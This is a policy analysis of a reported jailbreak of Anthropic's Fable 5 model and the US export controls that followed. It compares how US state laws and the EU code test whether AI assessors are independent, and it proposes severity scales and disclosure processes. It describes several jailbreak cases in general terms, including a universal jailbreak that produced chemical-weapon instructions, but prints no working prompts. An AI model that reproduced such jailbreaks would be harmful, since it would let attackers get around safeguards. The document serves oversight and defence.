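| Claim it supports | This safeguard failed in this way at least once | The company's claims and practices did or did not meet the criteria during this period, at this level of assurance |

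## How laws and official commitments define an independent assessor

The US government restricted Fable 5 under export-control powers that do not require an independent assessment. Illinois and California laws and a European code set independence requirements for assessors of AI models or their developers. Amazon would fail some of these requirements and might meet others.

A law can require a developer to obtain an outside assessment, require it to disclose whether it obtained one, or let a government restrict a model. These powers are separate, so a state may have a strict audit law but no power to withdraw a model, while another government may be able to withdraw one without an audit.

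### The legal basis of the June directive

The directive of June 12 was an "is-informed" letter. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses such letters to tell a company privately that it needs a licence for particular exports. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by a law firm, gives the two legal grounds in the letter:

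- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

Both grounds depend on the government's own judgement of risk. As Mayer Brown describes them, neither requires anyone outside the government to have tested the technology. Amazon's ties to Anthropic therefore probably did not affect whether the letter was lawful, although they gave officials good reason to check the report.

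The second ground does not fit a jailbreak well, because it concerns who might obtain a technology, whereas Amazon's report concerned what users could get Fable 5 to do. The administration's reported suspicion about Chinese access to Mythos would fit better. Officials could also argue that weak safeguards make a model more useful to a foreign intelligence service that already has an account.

Charlie Bullock, the LawAI researcher, considered the letter's legal basis very shaky, and other lawyers have explained the difficulty. When someone in France uses Claude, the model stays on a server and the user receives only its answers. According to Mayer Brown, Commerce had never treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as the controlled item. BIS also hadn't previously treated access to a model as an export.

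An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog considers whether the government could have relied on the models' answers instead, since users do receive those. But the letter named the two models and did not specify any controlled answers. Users have at most potential access to answers that a model has not yet produced, and BIS has said that potential access does not count as a release.

Rozenshtein (2026) was less sceptical than Bullock. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, written three days after the directive, he found the legal authority plausible and the facts unclear. Members of Congress were also uneasy, and told Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in a letter of June 18 that the action appeared to be a significant new use of export-control powers (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Commerce withdrew the controls on June 30, which removed the most obvious reason for a court to settle the matter.

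The government has answered its critics mainly on the facts. In *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, Lawrence (2026) reports that a senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in handling the concerns about Fable 5. This complaint is about the company's conduct and provides no new evidence about the model.

When Representative Pramila Jayapal questioned Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, he would neither confirm nor deny that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House before the letter, S&P Global reports. "It wasn't based on a phone call," Kessler said, adding that the government had evaluated the risks of spreading the model. Pressed on whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that assessment was the job of CAISI, another part of the department.

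If CAISI assessed Fable 5 before June 12, officials had better evidence than Amazon's report alone. CAISI is much more independent of Anthropic than Amazon is, because it has no shares in Anthropic and does not sell Claude. But it is part of the department that issued the letter, so it is not independent of the people who made the decision. S&P Global's account includes no date, method or result for any CAISI assessment.

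The government also restored access on its own judgement. In a letter of June 26, Lutnick wrote that he had "determined that appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5 (quoted in Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). Those partners and their foreign employees no longer needed a licence, and neither did Anthropic's foreign staff.

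Kessler's answer and Lutnick's letters do not resolve Bullock's objection. A careful assessment of Fable 5 would have made the decision wiser, but it could not make access to a model an export if the law does not treat it as one. The government has not given up the power to use export controls. In October, the Pentagon official Emil Michael told The Information that they can keep AI developers in line (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*).

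### Voluntary federal commitments

On June 2, ten days before the directive, the White House issued an executive order on AI innovation and security. According to Mayer Brown, the order set up a way for developers to work voluntarily with the government on releasing frontier models. Mondaq's *License To Model*, another legal analysis, describes the result as a voluntary review before release, backed by the threat of immediate export controls.

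A developer under that threat may find it hard to refuse. On June 26, a company that Mayer Brown does not name announced that it had shown its new models to the government. At the government's request, it was releasing them first to a small group of trusted partners. It called this a "short-term step" while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process. No law had required an assessment, but a government review had delayed the general release.

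In this arrangement the government does the assessing, so the order offers little help in deciding whether a private company counts as independent. The order's vulnerability clearinghouse would be a natural place to send a report like Amazon's, but a body that collects reports of flaws can accept them from anyone, including investors and rivals, so accepting a report would not show that the sender is independent.

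The White House Accord on Super Intelligence goes further, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it alongside President Trump on September 29. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The strength of its promise of an external auditor depends on how "external" is defined. For example, Accenture is external to Anthropic in the everyday sense, but the two run a joint business.

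The FRONTIER Act is a bill in Congress and will not bind anyone unless it passes. MLex (2026) reported on September 10 that federal AI legislation was still stalled. California's governor and the large AI companies were both asking Congress for national standards at the time.

### Duties to disclose in California and New York

Of the state laws discussed here, only California's SB 53 (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025) was in force when Anthropic released Fable 5. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. New York amended its RAISE Act before finalising it in 2026, and that law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

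Both laws require large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess their models, but neither requires them to hire an auditor, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a report before or when it releases a new model, summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk and the extent to which third-party evaluators took part. A developer that used no outside evaluators can meet this last requirement by saying so.

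SB 53 also does not define how independent a third-party evaluator must be. If Amazon had tested Fable 5 at Anthropic's invitation a week before the release, Anthropic could probably have listed Amazon as a third-party evaluator without mentioning that Amazon was a shareholder. The main safeguard would have been the law's ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and a prosecutor would have had to show that the omission misled people.

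Amazon tested the model after its release, so Anthropic had no Amazon testing to report at launch. Anthropic's system card did describe the work of its other outside testers, the kind of information SB 53 calls for. The law did not address whether those tests were long enough or whether Anthropic should have waited for UK AISI to finish.

Outsiders have few ways to enforce these duties. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that New York's law, like Illinois's, expressly bars private lawsuits. In California, only the attorney general can seek civil penalties, although employees can sue over retaliation for whistleblowing. A customer who thinks a developer has exaggerated its outside testing therefore has to persuade a public official to act.

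### Illinois's annual audits

SB 315 made Illinois the third state with a comprehensive frontier AI law, after California and New York, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). It copies much of the other two laws, including the duty to disclose the role of third-party evaluators, but is the first US law to require large AI developers to obtain independent audits.

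The duty covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train a model using over 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must hire an auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the state senate passed, sets a short test of independence for auditors. A developer may not hire an auditor if either company has a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, but the payment may not depend on the results. The auditor must also be competent, which includes having employed or contracted people with technical expertise in frontier safety.

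Amazon's shares in Anthropic would disqualify Amazon as an auditor, even if they carried no voting rights. Accenture is a harder case because the text does not define "financial interest". The text clearly allows an auditor to be paid a fee, so an ordinary contract cannot be enough to disqualify one, but a lawyer could argue either way about a joint business whose income grows as clients adopt Claude.

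The words "third party" add little to this test because they also cover ordinary customers. Elsewhere in the Act, a developer "deploys" a model when it makes the model available to a third party for use. Amazon was a third party to Anthropic in that sense, but the separate ban on financial interests excludes it from conducting the audit.

Auditors get access to everything they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of documents the developer has published. The developer can require them to read sensitive material on its premises and can restrict their notes. Their report covers whether the developer substantially complied, where it departed from the rules and how good its internal controls are. It also lists the audit staff and their conflicts of interest. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy, and explains the redactions as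 far as it safely can.

The audit report is much more detailed than anything known about Amazon's report, but neither the auditor nor anyone else has to certify that a particular model is safe to release. The auditor checks whether the company followed the Act and its own published framework for managing catastrophic risks. The audit happens once a year, so a developer can release a model months before an auditor looks at it.

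The Act's definition of catastrophic risk might leave out the misuse that Amazon studied. The risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The definition covers cyberattacks only if a model carries them out with no meaningful human oversight. If an attacker turned Fable 5's output into scripts by hand, as Amazon's researchers did, the attack would probably fall outside the definition because a person would be carrying it out.

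On the other hand, Anthropic's argument that other models could find the same flaws, one of its main arguments, would not help it much under this Act. The definition excludes information that people can already get in similar form, but only if they can get it from a source other than a foundation model. The models Anthropic referred to are all foundation models.

Illinois also requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and lets the public report them. A jailbreak that has harmed nobody is not such an incident under the Act, so Anthropic would have had no duty to report Amazon's finding. An auditor could still ask for the finding as evidence of how well Anthropic's controls worked.

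### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act imposes extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. It presumes this risk for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in Illinois. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out one way to meet those duties.

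The Code calls for independent external evaluators to test developers' models, in addition to the developers' own tests. Technology's Legal Edge, a law firm's blog, says the final version kept this requirement despite earlier discussion of removing it, and calls it mandatory. It is mandatory only for companies that sign the Code, as Anthropic did in 2025. The chairs who led the drafting call the Code a voluntary tool in a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute. Companies that do not sign can try to show in other ways that they comply with the Act.

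Samwald and colleagues define an independent evaluator mainly as one that does not depend on the developer for money, operations or management, and is free of the developer's control when it reaches its conclusions. The evaluator also needs expertise in the risk being evaluated and adequate information security.

This test works for a small contractor that needs a developer's next contract, but it fits Amazon poorly. Anthropic depends on Amazon for computing power and sales, whereas Amazon could survive without Anthropic. A regulator might still call Amazon's large stake in Anthropic financial dependence. Amazon could answer that its gains are on paper and that its business would continue without them.

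Amazon's report would still not have met the requirement. Under the Code, a developer should arrange the outside evaluation and complete its risk assessment before it puts the model on the European market. Amazon apparently acted after the release, without any arrangement with Anthropic, and studied one way around one set of safeguards. UK AISI's tests come closer to meeting the requirement because they took place before the release and UK AISI has no known commercial tie to Anthropic.

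A developer can skip outside evaluation in two cases, which Kris Yotam's wiki's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* summarises:

- It can show that its model is "similarly safe" to another model that already complies with the Code, for example because the two perform comparably on benchmarks.
- It cannot find a suitably qualified evaluator.

The first exemption makes sense for a minor update. Anthropic would have struggled to claim it for Fable 5, which was far more capable than any model it had previously offered to the public. The second exemption is a bigger gap because qualified evaluators are scarce. A developer that uses it decides for itself whether the risks are acceptable, though it must account for the added uncertainty.

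How much access evaluators should get is also unsettled. The Code requires signatories to provide appropriate access, information and time, but what is appropriate depends on the test. A developer could argue that a week with the public version is enough to look for jailbreaks, but an evaluator testing what the model could do after a jailbreak would need a version without the classifiers. An evaluator that runs out of time, as UK AISI did with Fable 5, also has no simple way under the Code to prove that it should have had more.

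The public may learn little from these evaluations, because the developer reports to the European Commission's AI Office and publishes a summary only if that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

### California's rules for auditors

On September 9, 2026, Newsom signed two laws that regulate assessors instead of requiring developers to hire them.

SB 813 gives California's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028 to decide how it will designate "independent verification organizations". The Office of Senator Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* calls this the first framework of its kind in the United States. But the text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), states that no developer has to hire such an organisation to build or run a model. A developer may still want to hire one, because a court can treat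 an audit as relevant but not conclusive evidence if someone sues the developer over harm.

The agency has to consider whether an applicant depends on the company it assesses for its operations or management, and whether it is free of that company's control. This closely resembles the European test, except that California deals with financial dependence separately. An applicant must manage its conflicts of interest so that financial relationships do not affect its judgement, and its fee may not depend on the result. The law does not expressly ban an applicant from owning shares in the company it assesses. Amazon could therefore argue that it should qualify if it kept its security researchers separate from its investment staff, and the agency would have to decide whether that was enough.

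Designated organisations report each year to the agency and the legislature on their methods and any changes in their governance or funding. They do not have to publish their findings on particular models.

AB 1405 is stricter. California has to set up a public register of AI auditors by January 1, 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may carry out a "covered AI audit", meaning one that examines the controls a company needs in order to comply with state law. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) reproduces the text, which includes these rules:

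- An auditor may not audit a company if it has a financial, business, employment or other relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. A reasonable fee does not count.
- An auditor may not evaluate its own work, including systems it materially designed or operated for the company.
- Individuals may not seek or accept a job with the company while they are auditing it.
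- Individuals who worked for the company on the subject of the audit in the previous 12 months may not join the audit.

The first rule would almost certainly exclude Amazon. The second could also exclude it from any audit that covered Anthropic's computing infrastructure, since Amazon runs much of that infrastructure.

The legislature weakened the rule on auditors' later employment. An earlier version would have barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after an audit. The final version lets an individual auditor start discussing a job with the company as soon as the audit ends, so someone who hopes to work there still has a reason to be lenient.

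Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's independence rules instead. That should make it easier for large accounting firms to enter the market, but they will still need people who understand AI safety.

The audit report goes to the company, and publication is not required. The report must describe the audit's limits, including anything within its scope that the auditor did not assess and any material gaps in access. That description would have been useful in June, when officials had a report on one technique but had to judge all of Fable 5's safeguards.

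California also uses the term "third party" differently from ISO/IEC. Both laws define an AI auditor as someone who works "on behalf of a third party", so the third party is the client. A company that tests a model purely for its own purposes is therefore not an AI auditor. If officials had asked Amazon to test Fable 5, Amazon would have come closer to the definition because it would have been working for someone else. Its testing still would not have been a covered audit unless it examined controls required by state law.

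That limit helps security researchers. If AB 1405 had covered all testing, a hobbyist would have needed to register with the state before looking for jailbreaks. Some cases are arguable, because a developer's classifiers may be among the controls it promised in a framework required by SB 53, but reporting one jailbreak is hardly an audit of those controls.

### How the tests of independence compare

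The instruments differ most in which ties they cover. The Illinois test covers financial interests in either direction, so it includes Amazon's shares but may not include a business partnership. The European Code and SB 813 mainly cover the assessor's dependence on the developer, which can leave out cases where the assessor is more powerful than the developer. AB 1405 covers the widest range of ties, but an official or a court has to decide when a tie would reasonably be expected to impair an auditor's judgement.

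The table gives the position in December 2026. "Before release" refers to the assessment or disclosure that each instrument requires.

| Instrument | Legal function | Test of independence | Before release? | What the public sees | Would Amazon's report satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice, from 2025 | Signatories must obtain outside evaluations, with two exemptions | No financial, operational or management dependence; free of the developer's control | Yes | A summary, where necessary | No: after release and not arranged by Anthropic |
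| Illinois SB 315, audits from 2028 | Large developers must obtain an annual audit and disclose the role of outside evaluators | No financial interest in either direction; pay not tied to results | Disclosure yes, audit no | A summary and a redacted audit report | No: Amazon owns shares, and the report was not an audit |
| California SB 53, from January 2026 | Large developers must disclose the role of outside evaluators | None | Yes, or at the same time | A report on each new model | No assessment required |
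| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developers must disclose how they use outside assessors | None | Yes, or at the same time | A report on each new model | No assessment required |
| California SB 813, criteria due by 2028 | Sets up voluntary designation of assessors | No operational or management dependence; managed conflicts of interest | No duty | The state's criteria | No: Amazon has no designation, though its shares might not rule one out |
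| California AB 1405, registration from 2029 | Regulates auditors but does not require an audit | No tie that would reasonably be expected to impair independence | No duty | A register of auditors | No: Amazon has too many ties, and the report was not a covered audit |
| Executive order of June 2, 2026 | Sets up voluntary cooperation with the government | None for private assessors | Voluntary | No duty on developers to publish | Not designed to certify private assessors |
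| White House accord, September 2026 | Voluntary promise of an external auditor | No enforceable test | No enforceable duty | No enforceable duty | No: a report on one jailbreak is not an audit |
| US export-control law, used in June 2026 | Lets the government restrict a model | None | Does not apply | Letters go privately to the company | Not needed: officials judge the risk themselves |

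## What to require before a release decision relies on a finding

The state laws and the European code cover audits and planned evaluations, and US export-control law leaves the judgment of risk to officials. None of them sets out a procedure for handling a report of a single jailbreak. Officials will usually have to combine the work of several testers, because none of those who examined frontier models in 2025 and 2026 had everything needed.

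| Tester | Ties to the developer | Protocol | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own staff | Employees | Own tests, some automated | Full | Results that Anthropic selects |
| Amazon | Investor, customer, supplier, distributor, rival | None known | A customer's and partner's | None |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, on each other | Rivals | Set tests with many runs | Public API, some filters relaxed | Both companies' reports |
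| Irregular | Paid by developers | Set hacking scenarios | Agreed by contract | After its customers speak |
| Public bounty hunters | Rewards from Anthropic | Own choice of attacks | An older model with similar safeguards | Anthropic's summary |
| UK AISI | No known commercial tie | Own methods | Final safeguards, for about two days | Own words, in Anthropic's card |
| Pliny | None known | None | The public model | Selected examples |
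| METR, inside Anthropic | Free tokens, no payment | One research question | Close to an employee's | Own report, with heavy redactions |
| CAISI | None commercial, but part of the department that restricted the model | Unpublished | Old and new safeguards | One sentence, from Anthropic |

UK AISI comes closest to meeting every requirement, but it ran out of time before Fable 5's release. Amazon had the skill to find a weakness but too many ties to judge how serious it was. A sensible procedure would let a firm like Amazon report a weakness and have a body like UK AISI check it. Since June, several organisations have proposed procedures or severity scales that could help.

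### A standing process in government

CNAS wants CAISI and the NSA to run a permanent process for jailbreak reports. Their staff would repeat each reported attack, test variations on it, and try it on other developers' models. They would then rate its severity, inform the rest of the government, and decide what they can safely tell the public.

The two agencies would also meet developers every month to discuss whether attackers or defenders are ahead, because this can change quickly. As of January 2026, Anthropic's new defences had withstood every attempt at a universal jailbreak. In February, UK AISI developed a stronger automated attack that needs only a model's responses. Officials who had followed this would have expected someone to find a weakness in Fable 5 soon after its release, and might have been less alarmed when Amazon did.

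CNAS would judge severity on four axes:

- **Universality:** whether the jailbreak works for one prompt, many prompts in one field or many in several fields
- **Depth:** whether it works for a single answer, a longer conversation or a long task in which the model acts by itself
- **Unlocks:** how dangerous the resulting content is, and whether people could get it elsewhere
- **Diffusion:** how many people can obtain or reproduce the technique

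Depth is a useful axis. UK AISI's jailbreak of Fable 5 worked on single questions but not reliably on long tasks. This was its main limit, and a scale without a depth axis could easily leave it out.

The response would then depend on the rating. The mildest option in CNAS's list is to fix the one jailbreak. Stronger options are to fix the safeguards more broadly, limit access to users with verified identities, and cut off public access. The government could also help likely targets strengthen their security. In June the government chose one of the strongest measures, although the public evidence about the finding justified only one of the mildest.

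The proposal's weakness is its choice of agencies. CAISI and the NSA have the skills and own no shares in developers, but CAISI belongs to the department that issued the June directive, and the NSA had reportedly pressed for export controls before Fable 5 came out. Officials who have already argued for a restriction are poorly placed to judge the evidence for it. UK AISI could retest the most serious cases to give the US government an outside check.

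### Anthropic's severity scale

In early July Anthropic published a draft of its Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, based on the four criteria it had outlined when the controls ended. The scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below.

A rater scores capability gain first. If that score is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however easy it is to use. A jailbreak scores the maximum of 4 if it either produces expert-level output or greatly speeds up an expert's work, and misuse would have severe consequences. Unreliable output lowers the score, because an attacker then needs an expert to pick out the answers that work.

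If there is some gain, the rater adds points for breadth, ease of weaponization and discoverability. A technique that works on only one vulnerability gets no points for breadth. A technique that is already public gets full points for discoverability, while one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets none. The level is 0 when the gain score is 0 and otherwise depends on the sum of all four scores.

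The rater may raise the resulting level but not lower it. Reasons to raise it include a single output that is dangerous on its own, such as an unknown critical flaw in widely used software, and a weakness the developer cannot fix soon.

Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, describes two of Anthropic's examples. Anthropic rates a publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks as CJS-4, and a harmless demonstration of a database attack, taken from common tutorials, as CJS-0.

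Another of Anthropic's examples is Log4Shell. This serious flaw in common logging software became public in December 2021. When no other tool could find it, a jailbreak that led a model to the flaw would have rated highly. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects Log4Shell. A rating therefore needs a date, and someone has to revise it as other tools improve.

### Scoring Amazon's finding

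According to Anthropic, weaker models could do everything Fable 5 did in Amazon's report. That implies a capability gain of zero, so the scoring stops there and the finding is CJS-0.

A sceptic could dispute that premise, because Anthropic ran the comparison itself. If the other models needed more help, Fable 5 would have saved an attacker some time, and a low but nonzero score would be fair. If the technique also let Fable 5 find flaws that no other public model can, the gain could be close to the maximum.

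| Axis | If Anthropic's comparison holds | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0 | Low if Fable 5 only saved time; up to 4 if it could find flaws that other models cannot |
| Breadth | Not scored | Above 0, since the technique worked on several vulnerabilities, but probably low |
| Ease of weaponization | Not scored | Uncertain: the request was simple, but the researchers finished the scripts by hand |
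| Discoverability | Not scored | Disputed at first; higher after the press described the method |
| Level | CJS-0 | Probably CJS-1 or above |

Because scoring stops if the gain is zero, a small disagreement about the gain can matter a lot. Suppose a rater would give the finding 1 for breadth, 2 for ease and 1 for discoverability. Those points count only if the gain is above zero, so raising the gain from 0 to 1 raises the total from 0 to 5. This gives a developer a strong reason to argue that the gain is exactly zero, and a critic a strong reason to dispute it.

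Discoverability is also hard to score, because Amazon's technique arguably fit both the lowest and the highest rating. Anthropic gives a zero to a technique that a trusted reporter is keeping confidential, as was the case here. But it gives the top score to a technique so easy to find that it might as well be public, and Amazon's researchers had found this one within about two days of the release. By June 15 newspapers had described the general method, so the score would have risen within days even though the model had not changed.

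The scale also has no measure of how likely it is that other jailbreaks exist. Officials worried most in June that the one already found might be a sign of more serious ones. A rater could raise the level for that reason, but would need evidence that the technique extends to more dangerous tasks, and nobody has published any.

### Who should own the scale

Anthropic has an obvious interest in how the scale works. Its main argument in June was that other models could do the same things, and under its scale, scoring stops if that is true. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* criticises the company's attempt to write rules for the whole industry, although it agrees that the jailbreak was minor. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* warns that a scale owned by the companies it rates will lack credibility, as would a scale that let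 software makers score their own flaws.

Amazon, Microsoft and Google are helping to draft the scale for rating jailbreaks. All three compete with Anthropic in some way, and Amazon reported the jailbreak in the first place, so they have little reason to accept a scale that favours Anthropic alone. But all three also sell Claude through their cloud services, and Amazon and Google own large stakes in Anthropic. Their rivalry does little to protect the public here, because all four companies would benefit if most jailbreaks rated low, which would give governments less reason to take models offline.

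The cost of finding a universal jailbreak varies widely between models. In July the nonprofit FAR.AI compared four models under identical conditions, using combinations of more than 60 publicly documented techniques. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that finding one cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and about $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The same search found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, which put the cost for those two above $14,200.

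Anthropic's draft does not specify whether a model that anyone can jailbreak for $58 counts as a tool attackers already have. If it does, one developer's poor safeguards lower the score of every jailbreak that unlocks the same abilities in a better-protected model. That correctly measures what a single jailbreak adds, but safeguards could then get worse across the industry while each new jailbreak still scored zero. A second rating, of how far a model falls short of its own developer's promises, would reveal that decline.

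The Frontier Model Forum has since published a similar scale. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* reports that version 1.0 rates jailbreaks from 0 to 3 on capability gain, scope, ease of deployment and ease of discovery. The Forum is taking comments until December 21 and advises against relying on the scale before then. It also stresses that a jailbreak with a score of zero can still be harmful and should be handled through ordinary security practices. The scale has broader backing than Anthropic's, but the backing comes from the same industry. Kumari's *Explained* lists OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the Forum's members.

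On the Forum's scale, a jailbreak gets a 3 for capability gain if the model performs about as well as it would without safeguards, and a 0 if existing tools perform just as well. On easy tasks, a jailbreak can meet both criteria. If Fable 5, Mythos 5 and the much weaker Haiku 4.5 all solve the same simple problem, the jailbreak has fully removed the safeguards but given the attacker nothing new. Because the Forum emphasizes comparison with existing tools, the score should probably be 0.

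Resilient Cyber would rather see the work move to an established security body such as OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software risks. OWASP is already developing a scoring system for AI weaknesses in general. The article's author discloses being one of its founding members. Others come from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud division, US government agencies, a bank and a university, so developers would share control with other organizations.

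Experience in software security also gives reason to be wary of relying on scores at all. For years, US agencies set deadlines for fixing software flaws largely by each flaw's score on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Resilient Cyber reports that the US cybersecurity agency CISA has dropped that approach because a score cannot show whether attackers are using a flaw or can reach the affected system. The danger of a jailbreak also depends on where it is used. A technique that works on a shop's customer-service chatbot is much more dangerous in an AI agent that can change a bank's live systems.

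### A clearinghouse for jailbreak reports

Amazon could take its finding directly to senior officials, but most researchers have no such contacts. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only frontier developers with a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI evidence of a universal jailbreak, including redacted proof that the model had given instructions for building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

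Official routes have drawbacks too. Both companies' bounties for chemical, biological and nuclear jailbreaks require confidentiality agreements, which can stop a researcher from warning a government or another affected developer. Anthropic's newer programme for Fable 5 doesn't require such an agreement. Anyone can submit a report, tell other developers and publish after agreeing the timing with Anthropic. However, the programme pays nothing and covers only cyber jailbreaks.

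Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to make four changes now:

- limit confidentiality to full prompts and harmful outputs, so that researchers can warn governments and other developers, and describe their work in general terms after a fix
- publish the criteria for a serious jailbreak, ideally with an appeal to an independent expert
- accept reports all year round, on all the most dangerous subjects
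- share data on jailbreaks and fixes with each other

A longer-term proposal is an independent clearinghouse that would receive reports, grade them with help from outside specialists, and notify all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time. The finder would keep the finding confidential for a limited period while developers worked on a fix, then publish it and receive a reward. The clearinghouse would also publish statistics on how often each model fails and how long fixes take.

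An independent clearinghouse would be modelled on CERT/CC, a centre at the Software Engineering Institute that has coordinated reports of software flaws since 1988. In July 2026 researchers from several US universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws into CERT/CC's process. The federal clearinghouse in the June executive order could do some of the same work, but an independent one would have no part in deciding whether to restrict an AI model.

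A clearinghouse might have helped a great deal in June. Anthropic would have received Amazon's report when the government did, instead of a verbal description and a deadline, and officials would have received a severity grade with the finding.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave expect developers to pay for the rewards, but a clearinghouse that also relied on developers for its own budget would have the same conflict of interest as an auditor paid by the company it audits. Gleave also has interests of his own, which the article discloses. He runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers including OpenAI and could gain work as an outside specialist, and he sits on METR's board.

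### Eight requirements

These proposals cover much of what a government or developer should ask for before relying on a finding to release, restrict, withdraw or restore a model. The full list below is an inference from these proposals and the events of June. The last column shows which parts someone has already proposed for jailbreaks.

| Requirement | What it means in practice | Basis |
|---|---|---|
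| A written report | The technique, the number of attempts and successes, and what the tester left out | Inference |
| Disclosed interests | Shares, contracts, sales and competing products, declared to whoever checks the finding | Inference from the rules for evaluators and auditors |
| Reproduction by a body without a stake | An outsider repeats the jailbreak and variations on it | CNAS for reproduction; inference for the lack of a stake |
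| Comparison with other available models | The same tasks and the same help for each model, including hard tasks | CNAS and Anthropic; inference for the hard tasks |
| A chance for the developer to answer | The full report and a fixed time to reply | Inference |
| A neutral severity rating | Someone other than the finder or the developer applies a published scale | Barton-Cooper and Gleave |
| A proportionate response | The mildest measure that deals with the danger | CNAS for matching response to risk |
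| A review date | The measure ends unless officials renew it and give reasons | Inference |

A written report should state its limits. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* makes this point about evaluations in general, because a safe test cannot fully reproduce a real network or crisis. For a jailbreak, the most useful figure to report is often the number of attempts.

Independent reviewers could check Amazon's report without making its sensitive details public. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) describes tests of eight models and an arrangement that allows controlled independent review while withholding details that would help attackers. Amazon could share its report on similar terms. The benchmark also pairs each request with a version that includes an attack. If a model answers 10% of harmful requests normally and 60% with the jailbreak, the jailbreak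 accounts for the 50-point difference. Without the first figure, a reader might attribute all 60% to the jailbreak.

Most skilled testers have some stake in the result. FAR.AI, for example, owns no frontier model, but it tests models for OpenAI, whose GPT-5.6 Sol did well on FAR.AI's leaderboard. It could reasonably check a Claude jailbreak if it disclosed its tie to OpenAI. When every available checker has some interest, two with different interests are better than one because they are less likely to make the same self-serving mistake.

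It is also practical to compare models from different developers. Besides FAR.AI's leaderboard, there is Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which has 78 public reports on model releases. Gray Swan keeps the test questions private so that developers cannot train on them. An official could use such results to see whether a weakness is common, while bearing in mind that Gray Swan hosted Anthropic's bounties. A new technique would still need to be tested separately across models.

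The record should include the developer's response, but the developer should not have a veto. Anthropic has an interest in calling a jailbreak minor, but it also has usage records that can show whether anyone has exploited the jailbreak. Two working days would be enough for a first reply to an ordinary report.

### Approving a model and restricting one

The order in which officials apply the requirements can depend on the decision. If a finding may lead them to restrict a model, they can have it reproduced first and consider the finder's motives later.

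The tester's independence matters most when officials approve a release, because the evidence for approval is usually that the tester searched for problems and found none. Before testing begins, officials should check the tester's ties to the company and settle how much time and access the tester will have.

Restoring a suspended model is also a form of approval. The main public figure in favour of restoring Fable 5 came from Anthropic, which reported that its new classifier blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. Resilient Cyber writes that CAISI independently verified this, but Anthropic did not say so in its announcement. Under the requirements above, a body with no stake in the decision would have measured the block rate and tested variations on the technique, since a classifier can learn to recognise one attack and miss a similar one.

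Anthropic's comparison with weaker models falls between the two cases. Anthropic had a stake in the reassuring result, but another tester could repeat the comparison with the same prompts. Anthropic could have made it much more persuasive by giving those prompts to CAISI and UK AISI.

### An urgent case

Suppose a hospital group's security team reports that a jailbreak lets a public model break into whole networks by itself, and that criminals are already trading the jailbreak. The team is a customer, so its finding is second-party, and nobody has reproduced it. Waiting two weeks for a full review could be disastrous if the report is right.

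To deal with this, the developer could temporarily block all multi-step hacking tasks, or allow them only for customers whose identity it has verified, while a neutral tester tries the jailbreak over the weekend. The restriction would end after 72 hours unless the tester had reproduced the jailbreak. Any extension would also require a comparison with other models and a severity rating. UK AISI took six hours to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 from scratch, so repeating one from written instructions should usually take less than a day.

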